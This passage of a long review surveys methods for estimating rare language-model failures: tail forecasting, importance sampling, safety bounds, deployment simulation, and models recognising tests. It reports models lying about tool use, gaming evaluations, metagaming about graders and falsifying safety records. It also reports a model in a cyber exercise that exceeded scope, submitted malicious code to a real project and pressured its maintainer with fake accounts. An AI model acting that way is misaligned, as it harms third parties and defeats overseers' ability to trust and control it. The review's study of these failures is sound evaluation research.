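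Gross and colleagues found that understanding a model better allowed shorter proofs. The main obstacle was what they call compounding structureless errors. An explanation never accounts for everything in the weights, and a proof has to cover the case where all the unexplained remainders push the output in the wrong direction. If 100 parts of a model each contribute an unexplained amount of up to 0.1, the proof must allow for a total of 10. If the amounts were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the total would typically be about 1. The researchers suggest accepting arguments about typical rather than worst-case errors, but such arguments would not be proofs.

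The models studied have a single layer and lack some standard parts of a language model, including the layers that contain its neurons. A few thousand random tests would also give a good limit on accuracy for such a task, with much less computation. The method would be more valuable for a property that sampling can't establish, but nobody has used it for something like "the model never gives harmful help". That would first require a mathematical definition of harmful help.

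*Evaluating Explanations* lists two later papers that use the method (Wu et al., 2024; Jaburi et al., 2025) and treats it mainly as a way to judge explanations. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand networks' mechanisms completely, but over the past year it has given full explanations of large models less priority and shifted towards work that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

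### Are neurons meaningful variables?

If neurons had clear meanings, people could judge inferred rules about them much as programmers judge Daikon's rules by reading the source code. They would have a reason to expect a rule such as "if the neurons for weapons and for instructions are on, the model refuses" to hold on untried prompts. They have no such reason when the rule is about neurons known only as 139445 and 52507.

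For years, most interpretability researchers thought that neurons rarely have such meanings. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. In 2023, an OpenAI project found that only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons were interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Many researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, additional networks trained to break activations down into units that are easier to interpret.

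Several studies in 2026 challenged this view. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a set of units as those from sparse autoencoders. In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimated that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata presents the 90% as a rough guide, since it depends on what counts as one job and how many weak activations one includes.

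*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's output. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron in a Llama model makes the output "John" more likely for questions about a password-cracking tool, John the Ripper, and for questions about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged only by what activates it, this neuron looks like a random mixture.

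This is good evidence that the older view was too pessimistic, but it doesn't support the CLIP rules. These studies examined neurons, while the CLIP rules use values from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a transformer adds its results. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, still expects superposition in the residual stream.

Rules about neurons may also have to be long. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same rise in error in 23 open models and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 neurons per token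 and the largest about 286,000. These counts are for predictions in general, and a single behaviour may depend on far fewer neurons. Still, Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get even one fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

The on/off patterns that solvers use also fit these findings poorly. Tigges and colleagues could describe strong activations much more precisely than weak ones, but an on/off rule treats an activation barely above zero the same as a very strong one. Prophecy's newer rules can use higher thresholds, which should help. In many current language models, a neuron that counts as "off" can also have a negative activation that still affects the output.

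For now, it is easier to use neurons to detect behaviour than to guarantee it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

The description of a neuron is itself a likely invariant, because researchers infer it from the texts on which they saw the neuron activate. Tigges and colleagues used descriptions to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would activate in a passage, but the test was easy because the comparison was with random text. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) objects that how interpretable neurons look depends on the dataset. One neuron in the Qwen study responds to Colorado but has a rare second role involving tornadoes. Anyone who sampled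 too little text to see that role would have labelled it a Colorado neuron, and every rule that relied on the label would have contained the same mistake.

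## Estimating failures too rare to appear in the test

A language model's next-token probabilities show how close it came to failing on an input it handled correctly, and testers can use them without knowing what any neuron means. Tests of ordinary programs rarely provide such a graded signal. A function that fails only at 7919 returns the right answer at 7918, with no sign that the next input will fail. When a model refuses a request, it may have had one chance in a hundred of complying or one in a billion, and a tester can try to estimate that chance from the token probabilities.

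*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the probability that a single sampled reply to it shows a given behaviour. The direct way to measure this is to sample many replies and count how many show the behaviour. Another way is to pick one specific harmful reply and multiply the probabilities the model gives to its tokens. This takes only a single run of the network, but it leaves out every other wording of the same content.

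Testing only one reply per request can miss rare failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five fairly small open models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful help on 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely token, but sampling 10,000 replies per request produced at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Another model judged the replies, so some of the increase may come from false alarms. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, it would flag at least one reply to about 63% of the requests even if every reply were harmless.

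### Extending a line from the ten worst queries

Jones and colleagues use elicitation probabilities to forecast failures in a deployment much larger than the test:

1. Measure the elicitation probability *p* of each of *m* test queries.
2. Convert each one to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For the *i*-th highest, estimate the survival probability *S*, the share of all possible queries that score higher, as i/(m + 1).
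4. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, to these ten points by least squares.
5. Extend the line to S = 1/n, the level that one query in *n* exceeds. This gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, which converts back to a probability as p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

Suppose a developer tests 999 queries. The highest elicitation probability is 0.001, the tenth highest is 0.000001, and the ten scores happen to lie exactly on a line. The highest score is −1.933, with ln S = ln(1/1,000) = −6.908. The tenth is −2.626, with ln S = ln(10/1,000) = −4.605. The slope is therefore

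a = (−6.908 + 4.605) / (−1.933 + 2.626) ≈ −3.32

and *b* is about −13.33. For a deployment of 100,000 queries, ln n is 11.51, so the forecast score is −0.55 and the forecast elicitation probability is 0.18. The line gives these values at other sizes:

| One query in | Score | Elicitation probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.63 | 0.000001 | measured |
| 1,000 | −1.93 | 0.001 | measured |
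| 10,000 | −1.24 | 0.03 | forecast |
| 100,000 | −0.55 | 0.18 | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 0.15 | 0.42 | forecast |

If the developer had sampled one reply to each of the 999 queries, the test would have had a more than 99% chance of finding no failures. Yet if the line holds, the chance that at least one of 100,000 users' queries gets a harmful reply is roughly three in four. Jones and colleagues call this probability the aggregate risk. They also found that it can be high even when no single query is very likely to cause a failure.

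Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives the reason for expecting a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three types of distribution. For one of them, the Gumbel distribution, ln S is approximately linear in the score when the score is high. Jones and colleagues support the choice of Gumbel with an analogy to how a model's prediction error falls during training. They present this as an intuition, so the main support for the line is how accurate its predictions have been.

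### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, using up to 100,000 machine-written queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most experiments, the elicitation probability was the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. They made forecasts from small sets of queries and compared them with the worst-query risk, the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set.

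Of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within one order of magnitude of the true value, meaning between a tenth of it and ten times it. Across all the sizes tried, 72% were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the other 28% must have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

The direction of the errors also matters, because a forecast that is too low gives developers false confidence. The method underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a log-normal fit, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The forecasts come without a margin of error, which Jones and colleagues leave to future work.

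In a smaller and more realistic experiment, they sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing a telltale keyword. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude. They also forecast how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet was to choose misaligned answers, such as power-seeking ones, to multiple-choice questions when its standing instructions varied. The average error for these forecasts was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal fit.

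The researchers needed to measure the true answer, so none of these deployments was more than a thousand times larger than its test. Forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion would extend the line across six orders of magnitude, twice as many as in their longest forecasts.

### When the line misleads

The forecast depends on two assumptions, both stated in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026). One is that the line stays straight out to the size of the deployment. It bends if, for example, the scores follow a normal distribution or have an upper limit. The other is that the test contains the kinds of query that score highest in deployment.

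The second assumption can fail even if the test queries are a random sample of real ones. Suppose one query in 10,000 uses an unusual phrasing that nearly always causes a failure. A test of 999 queries would include none of these about 90% of the time, and its ten highest scores would then all come from other queries. The developer in the example would still forecast a worst-query risk of 0.18 for 100,000 queries, although about ten of them would use the phrasing and almost certainly cause a failure. The zero-failure bound stays correct because it allows for failures on up to 0.3% of queries. It is much weaker, but it requires no assumption about the tail.

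Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on real user prompts that a moderation system had marked as toxic. The score was based on the probability that a reply begins with an offensive word. With 44 test prompts, the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was worst, the true probability was 5 to 246 times the typical forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to predict.

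Those factors probably overstate the usual error, since 44 prompts is a very small test and the researchers picked the worst size for each model. In another analysis, they forecast a similar score for deployments ten times the size of the test. On average, the forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000. A developer therefore can't correct the forecast by adding a fixed margin.

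Jones and colleagues also assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, though they acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model and users may find new uses for it. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that even when two distributions are almost identical by standard measures, their extreme scores can differ greatly if the deployment is large enough.

They propose training the model until the line fits. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold. Their first attempts on the toxic prompts ruined the models, and most replies then consisted of asterisks. A gentler version left nearly all replies to ordinary prompts normal and improved the forecast on 33 of 40 held-out sets of toxic prompts. The idea is unusual because developers would change the system to make an assumption about it true. Schwarzer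 and Niekum warn that training against a risk score can make the score a worse measure of risk, so developers would need to check the trained model with other tests.

### Sampling from a model that fails more often

These forecasts can only be as accurate as the elicitation probabilities they use. To measure a probability of one in 10,000 by counting, a tester needs tens of thousands of replies to a single query. Angell and colleagues reduce this number with importance sampling. They draw replies from a second model, called the proposal, that gives harmful replies more often, and then correct for the difference between the two models.

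Let p(x) be the probability that the target model writes reply *x*, let q(x) be the same probability for the proposal, and let h(x) be 1 if the judge considers the reply harmful and 0 if not. The elicitation probability is the sum of p(x)h(x) over all possible replies, and

Σ p(x)h(x) = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · h(x)

The right-hand side is an average over replies drawn from the proposal. To estimate it, the tester samples *k* of these replies, adds up the weights p(x)/q(x) of the harmful ones and divides by *k*.

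Suppose the target gives a harmful reply to some query once in 10,000 tries and the proposal does so half the time. If every harmful reply is 5,000 times more likely under the proposal, each gets a weight of 0.0002. Among 500 replies from the proposal, about 250 are harmful, so the estimate is about 250 × 0.0002 / 500 = 0.0001, which matches the target's true rate. With 500 replies from the target itself, the tester would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful replies.

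Importance sampling is unbiased, or right on average, as long as the proposal can produce every harmful reply that the target can, but a single estimate can still be far off. Suppose half of the target's harmful replies are of a kind that the proposal writes only once in 100,000 tries. A sample of 500 will miss that kind 99.5% of the time, and the estimate will be about half the true value. In the other 0.5% of cases, one such reply gets a weight of 5 and raises the estimate to about 0.01, a hundred times too high.

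The proposal should therefore fail often, but in the same ways as the target, so the most harmful proposal is not the best one. Angell and colleagues alter a copy of the target so that it refuses less, keep it close to the original, and choose the settings that should make the estimates vary least. This method requires access to the target's weights, so outside testers can't use it on most commercial models.

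The researchers checked the method against 10,000 ordinarily sampled replies per request. It generally gave matching estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and it could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The check is less reliable for the rarest failures. If the true probability is one in 10,000, there is a 37% chance that 10,000 ordinary replies include no harmful one, and the researchers left such requests out of the comparison. Some of their estimates, such as 5 × 10⁻¹² for one request to the model Phi-4, are too small for ordinary sampling to confirm.

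The same experiments give direct evidence about the uniformity hypothesis for inputs that mean the same. Another language model reworded 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around the target's refusals. For the Phi-4 request, the estimate rose from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 0.0015 with the worst rewording. Ordinary sampling confirmed the general pattern. Out of 100 requests to Llama-3.1-8B, 11 produced at least one harmful reply in 100 tries with the original wording, and 61 with the worst rewording. A tester who measures one wording precisely may therefore learn little about the others.

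Angell and colleagues then used the estimates for 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst case among the other 70%, with good results. But they seem to have split the rewordings at random, so nearly every request would have had versions in both groups. Predicting the worst case for new requests is probably harder.

### Other ways to reach rare failures

Importance sampling can also work on inputs. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes a method that learns which inputs a model tends to get wrong and samples those more often. For models with error rates between 0.1% and 0.01%, it estimates the error rate with a relative standard error of about 1%. Ordinary sampling would need about 100 million inputs to reach the same precision at an error rate of 0.01%.

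A search for inputs that trigger a rare failure can find none. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studies events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. For the rarest of them, importance sampling over inputs often finds no input that triggers the event and returns an estimate of zero, which a tester could easily mistake for evidence of safety.

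Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the target, so they don't need a proposal. They pause at intervals to compare the unfinished replies. If one looks likely to turn harmful, they can replace it with, say, ten copies that each carry a tenth of its weight and continue separately. They also drop some of the replies that look less likely to turn harmful and transfer their weight to similar ones. Misjudging which replies are likely to turn harmful makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. If the tester later changes the definition of a failure, the same replies still give an unbiased estimate.

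*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of wasteful behaviour such as extremely long replies. The method needs only prompts and replies, so it can be used on commercial models. It keeps the prompts with the longest replies, generates variations on them, and repeats this until replies reach the target length. If three rounds each keep the top 10% and a fifth of the final prompts reach the target, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.2, or one in 5,000.

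They applied this to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and could make an estimate from as few as 200 evaluations. But their prompts are strings of tokens derived from random numbers, and they warn that the results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

### Adding up harmful replies

All of these estimates can be too high or too low. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of a harmful reply to a given prompt.

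Like BEAVER, the tool behind the Enron privacy test, their algorithm explores a tree of possible replies, in which each branch is a token, and adds up the probabilities of beginnings that already count as failures. Suppose it searches part of the tree and finds two beginnings that the oracle classifies as harmful. The tokens in the first have probabilities 0.02, 0.5 and 0.1, so the model produces it with probability 0.001. The tokens in the second have probabilities 0.01, 0.3 and 0.1, which gives 0.0003. No reply can start with both, so the risk is at least 0.0013. Unexplored branches can add to that total but can't reduce it. This lower bound has no sampling error, so it needs no confidence level.

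The argument requires that a harmful beginning stays harmful whatever follows. A list of forbidden words meets this condition because later text can't remove a word that has already appeared. Nazeri and colleagues use such lists in three of their four experiments. But a word list also counts a refusal as harmful if it mentions a forbidden word. If a reply begins harmfully and turns into a warning, a judge based on meaning might classify the beginning as harmful but the full reply as harmless, and the bound would no longer be guaranteed.

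The tree is too large to search completely, so the algorithm uses the model's activations to choose the branches that look most likely to become harmful. If the activations are a poor guide, the algorithm finds fewer harmful replies and the bound is lower, but still correct.

With a budget of 1,000 generated tokens per setting, ordinary sampling found no harmful replies, so its lower limit was zero. The tree search nearly always gave a positive lower limit, ranging from about 4 × 10⁻³⁴ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁶. The comparison favours the tree search because, judging by the published intervals, ordinary sampling produced only about 11 to 95 replies.

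A positive bound is not very surprising, because softmax gives every token a probability above zero, apart from rounding. Unless the system excludes unlikely tokens, the model can produce any reply, so we can reject the claim that it will never produce a harmful one without running a test. The size of the bound matters more than the fact that it is positive. At 1.3 × 10⁻⁶, a million people sending that prompt would get at least one harmful reply on average, while a bound of 4 × 10⁻³⁴ is no reason for concern.

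Nazeri and colleagues can prove a lower bound on the probability that a prompt produces a harmful reply, but a low bound is no reason for reassurance, because the search may have missed harmful branches. Proving that a prompt is safe requires an upper bound, which a tester can calculate by adding up the probabilities of the confirmed harmless replies and subtracting the total from 1. If those replies have a total probability of only 30%, the risk could still be as high as 70%. BEAVER calculates both bounds. This works best for short replies with few likely alternatives.

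Each bound also applies to a single prompt and a single way of sampling replies. For one prompt to a small Llama model, raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 increased the bound from about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ to 4 × 10⁻⁷.

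## Whether test inputs match real use

A bound or a forecast describes the inputs the tester drew, but a developer usually wants to know about the inputs users will send after release. The two may follow different distributions. A model may also detect that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and act differently as a result.

### When users send different inputs

Let q(x) be the probability that the model fails on input *x*, and let T(x) and U(x) be the probabilities of drawing *x* in the test and in real use. The two failure rates are

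test: Σ T(x) q(x)

use: Σ U(x) q(x)

Random sampling gives an upper limit on the failure rate for inputs drawn from the test distribution. To limit the failure rate in use, the tester also needs to know how much more common an input can be in use than in testing. If no input is more than *c* times as likely in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is at most *c* times the rate for the test distribution. For example, if 3,000 random tests without a failure give an upper limit of 0.1% for the test distribution, the limit for use is 2% when *c* = 20.

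Nobody can calculate *c* for a language model, and it may not exist. If 5% of users write in a language that the tests leave out, the model could fail on all their messages and still pass.

### When the model recognises the test

A sorting program treats a list the same way whether a tester or a customer supplied it, unless someone wrote the program to detect tests. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and turn on their full pollution controls only then, so the cars passed in the laboratory but exceeded the limits on the road. A programmer had to write that behaviour, and an inspector with the source code could have found it. In a neural network, similar behaviour can develop during training without anyone intending it.

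Suppose a model recognises every test and never fails one, but fails on 1% of inputs in real use. Three million tests without a failure would put the upper limit on its failure rate at 0.0001%, which is 10,000 times too low. Running more tests would only give a more precise estimate of how the model behaves in tests.

Test results can also mislead when the model recognises only some of the tests. If the same model recognises 99% of them, its failure rate in testing is 0.01%, and it has a 74% chance of passing all 3,000. A tester who knew which tests the model had recognised could discard those, but only about 30 would remain, and passing all 30 would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 9.5%.

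Any cue that reveals a test is part of the input, so this is also a difference between two distributions. But if every test prompt contains a cue that real prompts lack, no value of *c* relates the two distributions.

### Replaying real conversations

Developers can reduce both problems by taking their test inputs from real use. In June 2026 OpenAI published a method for this called Deployment Simulation, which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe in detail:

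1. Pick users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, after removing information that identifies people. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before, and add any to the list of categories.
4. Have a grading model label every reply for each category. The share of replies with a label is the forecast for that category.
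5. Freeze the forecasts and the grading instructions. After release, apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model and compare.

The last step is unusual because it can show that these forecasts were wrong. Nobody later checks the results of most safety tests against real use.

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four releases in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4 they forecast the rates of 20 behaviours, of which 11 concerned harmful content, such as harassment, and nine concerned conduct, such as lying about a tool's results. They left out business accounts, API use, conversations with file attachments and users who don't allow OpenAI to use their data, so the forecasts don't cover them.

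Some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were made after its release. The team registered a first set on 6 March 2026, then improved the simulation after the release and registered a second set on 20 April. Nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes by then, so the outcomes couldn't have influenced the forecasts. The forecasts for the earlier releases were retrospective.

### How the forecasts turned out

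The simulation succeeded most clearly at predicting whether a type of harmful content would become more or less common in real use. Across three releases, the real rate of a type of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of them. OpenAI's existing "Challenging Prompts" tests, which consist of real prompts that had previously led to misbehaviour, did so in 7.

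Three of the existing tests' six wrong predictions concerned extremist content. Those tests had found no extremist-content failures in any of the models, so they could not predict a change, and the researchers counted these ties as wrong. Without the extremism cases, the simulation would be right in 9 out of 10 cases and the existing tests in 7 out of 10. The simulation would still be better, but ten cases are too few to say by how much.

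Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 combinations of behaviour and release. A high correlation is easy to get here because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others in every model. For the 20 GPT-5.4 behaviours, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 when using the previous model's rates as the forecast.

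The researchers had registered the hypothesis that their forecasts would beat such a "no change" forecast. The results gave no support for it (p = 0.66). The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. These are some of the rates per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | Previous model, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
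| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. Under the researchers' scoring rule, it lost slightly more on fabricated facts than it gained from this prediction, and most of its overall deficit came from calculator hacking.

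In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast for how often this would happen was too low by a factor of 21. A developer who compared the forecast with the previous model's rate would have expected the behaviour to almost disappear, but it became three times as common.

The simulation was more accurate than a prediction of no change in 8 of the 11 cases where a behaviour's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. This is some evidence that the simulation helps when it matters most. But developers don't know in advance which behaviours will change, so they can't rely on it only for those.

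OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all forecasts, which is accurate enough to distinguish a behaviour that occurs in one reply in 1,000 from one that occurs in one in 50,000. It also reports that the largest errors are roughly ten times bigger, and that the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million.

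### Looking for misbehaviour nobody has named

In Step 3, the researchers try to find failures without first stating a property. They know of one new kind of misbehaviour in the ChatGPT traffic they studied, calculator hacking in GPT-5.1. They found it when they ran the search retrospectively on a simulation of that release. This is encouraging, but it is a single case and the behaviour was fairly common.

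Researchers searched about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 after its release and found no new kind of misbehaviour. They conclude that any new kind occurred in at most about one reply in 35,000. A behaviour at that rate would appear 20 times on average in the sample, and the chance of it appearing fewer than ten times is 0.5%. If there were up to ten new kinds, the chance of missing any would be at most 5%.

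The calculation assumes that the automated search finds every kind of misbehaviour that appears at least ten times. Its one success, with calculator hacking, is weak evidence that it finds every kind. The limit of one in 35,000 is therefore only as reliable as the search, however large the sample.

### Where the errors came from

Because GPT-5.4 is now in use, the researchers could simulate it on its own conversations as well as on those of its predecessor, GPT-5.2. They used this to separate two causes of error:

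- If the simulation on GPT-5.4's own conversations gives a different rate from real use, the simulated environment must differ from the real one.
- If the simulation gives different rates on the old and the new conversations, users' prompts must have changed in a way that matters.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was an engineering problem that they have since fixed. They had generated the simulated replies with different software from the software that serves users.

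Tools are harder to simulate because the results of searching the web or editing files depend on the state of the outside world, which has changed since the original conversation. Letting an untested model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict.

The researchers therefore had another language model imitate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used a coding agent. They gave a judge model a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked it to pick the real one. At first it picked the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the imitator the original session, a copy of the code from that date, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. With these, the judge picked the simulated continuation 49.5% of the time, close to the 50%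 expected from guessing. A better judge might still find differences, but this is good evidence that simulated tools can be realistic.

OpenAI has since used the method for newer models. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, it ran a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in the simulation as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

The small effect of changed prompts is reassuring only for ordinary upgrades. All four releases were versions of the same chat product, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would work after a sudden change in what a model can do. If a new model is the first that can book flights, old conversations don't show how people will use that ability. Misbehaviour rates also varied a lot from week to week within a single release, though updates to the model's standing instructions may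 partly explain this.

Each simulation also covers only the next reply. The new model continues a conversation in which the old model wrote all the earlier replies, so the test can miss problems that build up as users respond to the new model. In preliminary experiments, simulating several replies didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

### How often models recognise tests

The same project measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. A separate copy of the model read each finished conversation and judged whether it came from a test. Two monitors checked the model's reasoning, the text it writes before its answer. One flagged statements that this might be a test of the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, and the other flagged metagaming, which is reasoning about how the task is graded or who is watching.

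| Source of the conversations | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment Simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

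The first column measures whether the model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it notices one unprompted. The judge relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions. Its mistakes on real conversations mainly involved people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

For a forecast, awareness of being tested needs to be equally common in the simulation and in real use, but it doesn't need to be zero. If a model suspects a test in 5% of conversations in both, and behaves better in those conversations, the simulated failure rate is still an unbiased estimate of the real one. The simulation does very well by this standard. The model could recognise almost every traditional test, so a low failure rate on those tests could come from recognition.

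However, GPT-5.2 was replaying conversations from its own release, so these measurements don't cover a new model continuing an older model's conversations. The new model might detect that the earlier replies aren't in its own style.

### Behaving well because someone may be watching

Schoen and Nitishinskaya argue in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) that evaluation awareness is too narrow a concept. They give the example of a model that follows an instruction because a monitor might catch a violation. The model may have no view on whether it is in a test or in real use, but its good behaviour depends on believing it might be watched. It could misbehave with real users whenever it concludes that nobody is keeping records.

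They traced this reasoning through the training of o3, an older OpenAI model. During a stage that rewarded only success at tasks, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tests. Metagaming also increased, even in tests where the length of the reasoning barely changed, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase.

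The increase in reasoning about evaluation depended on what the model could gain. In one test, this reasoning became more common during training when, under the instructions, a score above a certain threshold would prevent the model's release, but not when a score below the threshold would.

Later training had mixed effects. In a test of whether the model would falsify safety records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of runs and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or learned not to write down its reasoning about graders. A tester who discards every run with visible metagaming could therefore still be left with many runs affected by it.

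### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside evaluators can't see OpenAI's private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried using WildChat instead, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to older ChatGPT models in return for letting researchers publish their chats.

Williams and colleagues had newer models write the last reply in about 100,000 WildChat conversations, then compared the rates of misbehavior with those in real use. They report that for three GPT-5 models, the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The method is useful for telling common failures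 from rare ones, but weak for choosing between similar models.

WildChat did worst on behaviours involving tools and longer tasks, which its mostly short chats rarely include. Sheahan and Carroll report errors on these behaviours about 37 times as large as those on other behaviours. That figure is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 across all types of misconduct, but a test that leaves out a whole kind of use would be expected to do poorly on it. Hiding the models' reasoning from the grader, as outside evaluators usually must, raised the average error only from 3.6 to 4.0.

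Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 of the conversations. Eleven of the models had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents scenarios to provoke serious misbehaviour, and their ranking by those scores was almost identical to their ranking on the conversations. One explanation is that a model's behaviour in ordinary chats is some evidence of how it would act when the stakes are high. But they caution that Petri's overall scores may instead mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as invented facts. If so, the agreement between the two tests is weak evidence about rare and serious failures.

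### Replaying a real attack

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute had Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, try to break into a simulated network in an exercise with real internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

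In this case, the model behaved badly towards real people while writing that those people were part of a simulation. This differs from the usual worry that a model behaves well because it recognises a test.

The institute then replayed the incident without internet access and changed the information given to the model. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) started from the summary the model would have had of its work just before submitting the code. They added up to 16 clarifications, such as the fact that the maintainer's account was much older than the exercise, and let the model continue with simulated tools. This is close to a metamorphic test, in which more evidence that the target is real should make an attack less likely.

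Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs with all 16 clarifications, so the rate is at least 86% with 95% confidence. When the summary also included an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

These rates refute the claim that Mythos 5 would have stopped if it had known the maintainer was real. They don't measure how often the model attacks people in general, because every replay began with an attack already under way.

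With about four clarifications, the model usually said, when asked, that continuing the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With more clarifications, it said this more often, but its attack rate stayed the same. A tester who only asked questions would have concluded that the model understood the limits. Five of the other six models compared also often attacked in situations where they said that attacking would harm real people.

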